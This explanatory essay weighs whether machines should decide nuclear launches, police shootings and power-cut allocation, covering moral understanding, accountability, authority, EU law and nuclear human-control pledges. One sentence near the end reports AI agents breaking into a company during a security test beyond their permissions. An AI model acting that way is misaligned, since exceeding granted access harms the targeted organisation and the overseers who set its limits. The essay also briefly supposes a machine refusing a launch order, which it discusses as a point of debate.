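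Eggert contrasts criminal sentencing with sorting recycling. A defendant's interest in being sentenced by a human who understands moral considerations might be enough to rule out using a machine, whereas nobody has that kind of interest in who sorts the bottles. She leaves open where the line falls between these cases, but thinks receptiveness to moral considerations probably matters most in judgements about what is just, and in decisions to override an innocent person's rights to prevent something worse. Her objection therefore applies well beyond weapons, since scoring patients for liver transplants involves judging what is just, and a car that swerves towards a bystander arguably overrides an innocent person's rights.

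Eggert argues that we owe it to one another to entrust moral judgements only to agents that can want to do the right thing. This is why we would not appoint a psychopath as a criminal judge. Some human judges may be no better, but she thinks this only shows that some humans shouldn't be judges either. She treats the lack of this capacity as a reason against entrusting an agent with moral judgements, though one that other considerations can outweigh.

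Could a machine make up for this by following a good set of moral rules? Eggert discusses a thought experiment, adapted from the philosopher John Searle, in which someone in a closed room answers moral questions by looking them up in a rulebook. The person's answers may all be correct, but she doesn't know what is at stake in them. Eggert finds this unsatisfying because acting morally includes knowing what you are turning down. A defendant might reply that he cares more about getting the correct sentence than about what the judge knows. Some probably would. Bonnefon and colleagues describe growing evidence that groups who feel at risk from biased human decisions may be the least averse to letting machines decide.

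### Launching nuclear weapons on warning

Launching on warning means firing nuclear missiles when satellites and radar report an incoming attack, before the enemy's warheads can destroy the missiles. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and the US president might have less than ten minutes to decide. Similar time pressure is an argument for letting a ship's gun fire automatically, but a gun that fires by mistake usually destroys an object, whereas a mistaken launch could start a nuclear war.

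On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. The system had misidentified sunlight on clouds as launches. A machine programmed to launch on that signal would have done so. But one good decision doesn't show that people are generally better at this. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after mistaking it for a fighter jet.

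The contingent objection is strong here because real attacks are rare. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance of a real attack in any year, and a warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises one false alarm a century. Each year, the chance of a true alarm is 0.00099 and the chance of a false one is about 0.01. When the alarm sounds, the probability that the attack is real is therefore 0.00099 ÷ 0.01099, or about 9 per cent. Engineers could improve the system, but they cannot check its record against real attacks, because there haven't been any.

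Judging nuclear launches by intention gives an odd result. If a government fires at cities to carry out a threat, the deaths are part of the plan. If it fires at missile silos, it can say that it wants only the silos destroyed, even though the blasts and fallout may kill millions. The doctrine of double effect would still condemn most such launches because the harm is out of proportion to the good, but that objection applies equally to a president who gives the order. So someone who thinks a machine must never launch at silos either needs another reason.

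One reason to keep the decision to launch a nuclear retaliation from AI is that a leader who understands what millions of deaths mean may refuse to retaliate, even after promising to. Supporters of automatic retaliation count this against human control, because an enemy who expects hesitation may be less afraid to attack. Accountability is a weaker reason, since there may be no courts left after a nuclear war. It can only work beforehand, by making leaders more careful because they expect blame.

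### Lethal force by police robots

In July 2016, a gunman in Dallas shot five police officers dead, and police killed him by sending a bomb-disposal robot towards him with an explosive. In 2022, San Francisco's legislators approved a policy that let police use robots to kill in extreme circumstances, then reversed it a week later after protests. Both cases involved remote-controlled robots, which leave the decision to kill with a person. The question here is whether police should let a robot decide for itself to shoot a suspect.

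A police officer may shoot because she reasonably fears that she is about to die. A police robot has no life to defend, so it could keep talking, or let the suspect shoot it, and use lethal force only to protect other people. Robots might therefore kill fewer suspects than officers do.

The objection about intention rules out a police robot only on Quinn's version of the doctrine of double effect, as with the car that rams a gunman. Police usually shoot to stop a threat, so the plan can succeed even if the suspect survives, but the robot still deliberately involves him in it.

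The soldiers' contract that Skerker and colleagues describe does not apply to police robots, because a suspect has not joined an army in exchange for permission to attack the police. A soldier can be a lawful target in war even while asleep, but police may normally kill someone only as a last resort and because of what he is about to do. A police robot would have to judge whether a man with a knife is threatening his neighbour or himself, which is hard for officers too.

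Police also have to answer to the people they police. A court can try an officer for manslaughter, but if a robot shoots the wrong person, the city can pay damages and there may be no one to try. A community could pass a law permitting robots that decide when to shoot, as San Francisco briefly did for remotely controlled ones. That would settle who chose the policy, but a critic could still hold that no legislature has the right to hand that decision to a machine.

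### Choosing who loses power

Machines already cut off electricity without human approval. If a power station fails and demand exceeds supply, the grid's frequency falls within seconds, and automatic switches disconnect some customers to prevent a wider blackout. On 9 August 2019, such switches cut off about a million customers in Britain, including Newcastle Airport. Engineers had set the rule in advance, and no operator could have chosen which districts to disconnect in the time available.

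In a long power shortage, there is time to choose whose power to cut. During the winter storm of February 2021, the Texas grid operator ordered power cuts that lasted days in some places. The state attributed 246 deaths to the storm, most of them from cold. Local companies spared circuits that served hospitals, so the hospitals' neighbours kept their power too.

Suppose a city has to make six hours of power cuts and can divide them among three districts. The danger of a cut rises faster than its length, because homes get colder by the hour. Let the expected deaths in a district be *k* × *h*², where *h* is the number of hours without power. In districts A and B, *k* is 0.1. District C has older houses and more frail residents, so its *k* is 0.4.

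| Plan | Hours in A | Hours in B | Hours in C | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off A alone | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Equal hours | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.4 |
| Fewest deaths | 2 h 40 min | 2 h 40 min | 40 min | 1.6 |

A machine that minimises deaths would leave districts A and B without power four times as long as district C. That is probably the best plan, but residents of A could reasonably ask who decided that preventing deaths matters more than sharing the outages equally. They might also object if the software gave priority to factories or to districts that pay more for electricity.

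Nobody intends these deaths, so an objection to intended killing does not apply to the plan. The objection from understanding applies at two points, because someone has to judge what is fair and then apply that judgement. If an elected council debates and publishes the priorities, people who understand the stakes have made the moral choice, and the software only calculates the hours. But if the software learns its own priorities from past power cuts, nobody has made that choice, and the residents of A have nobody with whom to challenge it.

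### Where the explanations agree and part

| Explanation | Nuclear launch on warning | Police robot | Power cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended killing | Rules out a strike meant to kill people, but gives no special reason against one on silos | Rules it out only on Quinn's version | Does not apply |
| Lack of understanding | Counts against it | Counts against it | Counts against software that sets priorities, less against software that applies a council's |
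| Accountability | Counts against it, mainly before the event | Counts against it | Satisfied if a public body publishes the rule and answers for it |
| Legitimate authority | Counts against it | Counts against it unless a law can permit it | Satisfied if elected people set the priorities |

All four explanations count against letting a machine launch missiles at a city. They differ over launching at missile silos, where a critic who relies only on intention has the weakest objection, even though that decision could kill more people than any of the others. For power cuts, the explanation based on intention permits a fully automatic choice, while the other three permit a machine only to carry out a decision that people have made, much as the liver scheme applies a published formula.

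A person can reasonably accept automatic power cuts and reject a police robot, because only with the power cuts can people set the rule and leave the machine to apply it. A council can write down in advance how to share six hours of cuts among three districts, but it can't describe every threatening person in advance, so the robot would have to judge for itself who is a threat.

### What happens as AI improves

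An objection based on machines' lack of understanding may stop applying as AI improves, though philosophers disagree about whether it will. Carissa Véliz argues that algorithms cannot be moral agents because they cannot feel, and so cannot know what it is to hurt someone. On her view, no improvement in reasoning alone would answer the objection. Jen Semler, in more recent work, argues that moral agency does not require consciousness. If she is right, a machine could in principle understand a moral reason and act on it without feeling anything.

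Today's chatbots can identify the moral features of a situation and reason about them, at least well enough to give advice that people prefer to a human ethicist's. Showing that a chatbot cares about getting the answer right is much harder, since it could produce the same words whether or not it cared. But if a machine did have all three parts of moral receptiveness, Eggert's objection would no longer apply to it, and neither would Skerker and colleagues', which also rests on moral understanding. Armies might not want such a machine, because one that understood what a nuclear launch meant might refuse to carry it out.

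Making a sentencing system more accurate does not make anyone answerable for its mistakes. If wrongful sentences fell from ten in every 100 to one, nine fewer people would have a complaint, but the remaining one would be no better able to hold anybody responsible. A law would help him if it named a person or office that had to hear his complaint and could correct the sentence. A legislature could pass that law as easily for a poor system as for an excellent one. Eggert's point that preventing harm usually matters more than redressing it still holds, so the benefits of a much better machine could outweigh this objection, though they would not answer it.

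Authority is more contested. The philosopher Seth Lazar holds that power must be justified by what people use it for, how they use it, and who holds it. Better performance mainly helps meet the first requirement. For example, a stranger who would run your city better than its council still has no right to take over.

Joseph Raz's account of authority is less favourable to the objection. On his view, an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. An AI could therefore acquire authority over power cuts simply by becoming better than any council at allocating them. Raz made an exception for matters on which it is more important to decide for oneself than to decide correctly, so the objection depends on whether a given decision is of that kind. How many minutes C spends without power is probably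 not such a matter, but whether to value equal hours above fewer deaths plausibly is, and it would be strange if the choice to fight a nuclear war were not.

We also have a reason to distrust present systems, though better controls could remove it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test, going well beyond what they had permission to do.

### The right to a human decision in Europe

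European law gives people a right that resembles the broader objections. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, people have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing of personal data if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Being refused a loan can count as such an effect. The right doesn't cover decisions that are needed for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent, though in the contract and consent cases the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it, which makes it harder to avoid the rule by having a person sign off on the loan decision.

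The right does not depend on anyone's death or intention. It is closest to the objection from accountability, because it guarantees that there is somebody to complain to. A person can waive it by consenting, so it doesn't imply that machine decisions are wrong in themselves.

A different law governs the police, and it forbids solely automated decisions with adverse effects on a person unless legislation permits them and provides at least a right to human intervention. That right would not help someone a robot had already shot. Residents of a district that loses power would usually have no individual right under either law, because the software need not process their personal data.

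The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, fills some of these gaps. It lists high-risk uses, including systems that help judges interpret the facts and the law, systems that sort emergency patients, and safety components in the electricity supply. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee, override and stop them. The Act therefore requires the kind of supervision a ship's crew has over its gun, without requiring a person to make each decision. In 2026 the EU postponed the duties for these uses until December 2027.

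The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would govern software that rations electricity but not software that launches missiles. The main reason is constitutional, since the EU's treaties leave national security to its member states. The laws of war also apply to weapons separately. The exclusion would be absurd if it were meant to rank the two kinds of software by moral importance.

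### Human control of nuclear weapons

The best-known limit on AI in nuclear decisions comes from a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in Peru on 16 November 2024. The two leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use ...", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary made the same point. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said it was the first time the two countries had made the statement (*On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, White House, 2024). The statement is one line in a meeting summary, which doesn't define human control or provide a way to check compliance.

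The wording covers only the decision to use the weapons. Software could still detect the launch, classify it and recommend a response, and a president would then have minutes to agree. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also controlled the decision to fire, but not the classification it was based on. So with launch on warning, much of the danger lies in the information given to the person deciding.

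Britain and France have affirmed that they will maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about nuclear weapons, according to the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The Assembly adopted that resolution on 1 December 2025, demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole. Its reasons included shortened response times and flawed AI outputs. It also urged nuclear states to publish policies ruling out systems that start a nuclear launch decision on their own.

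The resolution passed by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, note that every nuclear-armed state either opposed it or abstained, so China must have abstained, and neither government behind the 2024 statement supported the wider demand.

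The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links the American vote against the resolution to a general resistance to global controls on AI, so the vote does not imply support for letting machines launch nuclear weapons. Congress had already supported human control in the defence act for 2025. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* summarises the provision as keeping "positive human actions" in the president's decisions to use nuclear weapons. It permits AI in early warning, according to *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* by Encode, an advocacy group that helped to develop the provision. India told a UN debate on 19 October 2026 that humans should take the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

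Two participants in a dialogue between American and Chinese experts proposed firmer limits in September 2026, as reported in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants explicit bans on AI that decides by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems, and protections for energy, finance and healthcare. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, would let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. An AI that attacked a power grid would also be choosing which districts lose power, and here somebody might well intend that harm. Jiang also asks for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same phrase for very different amounts of machine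 autonomy.

Neither government has endorsed these proposals. On 19 November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) does not mention AI or human control. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that the declaration set out no steps for managing nuclear risks. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons on its own, but have not formally committed to renouncing one.
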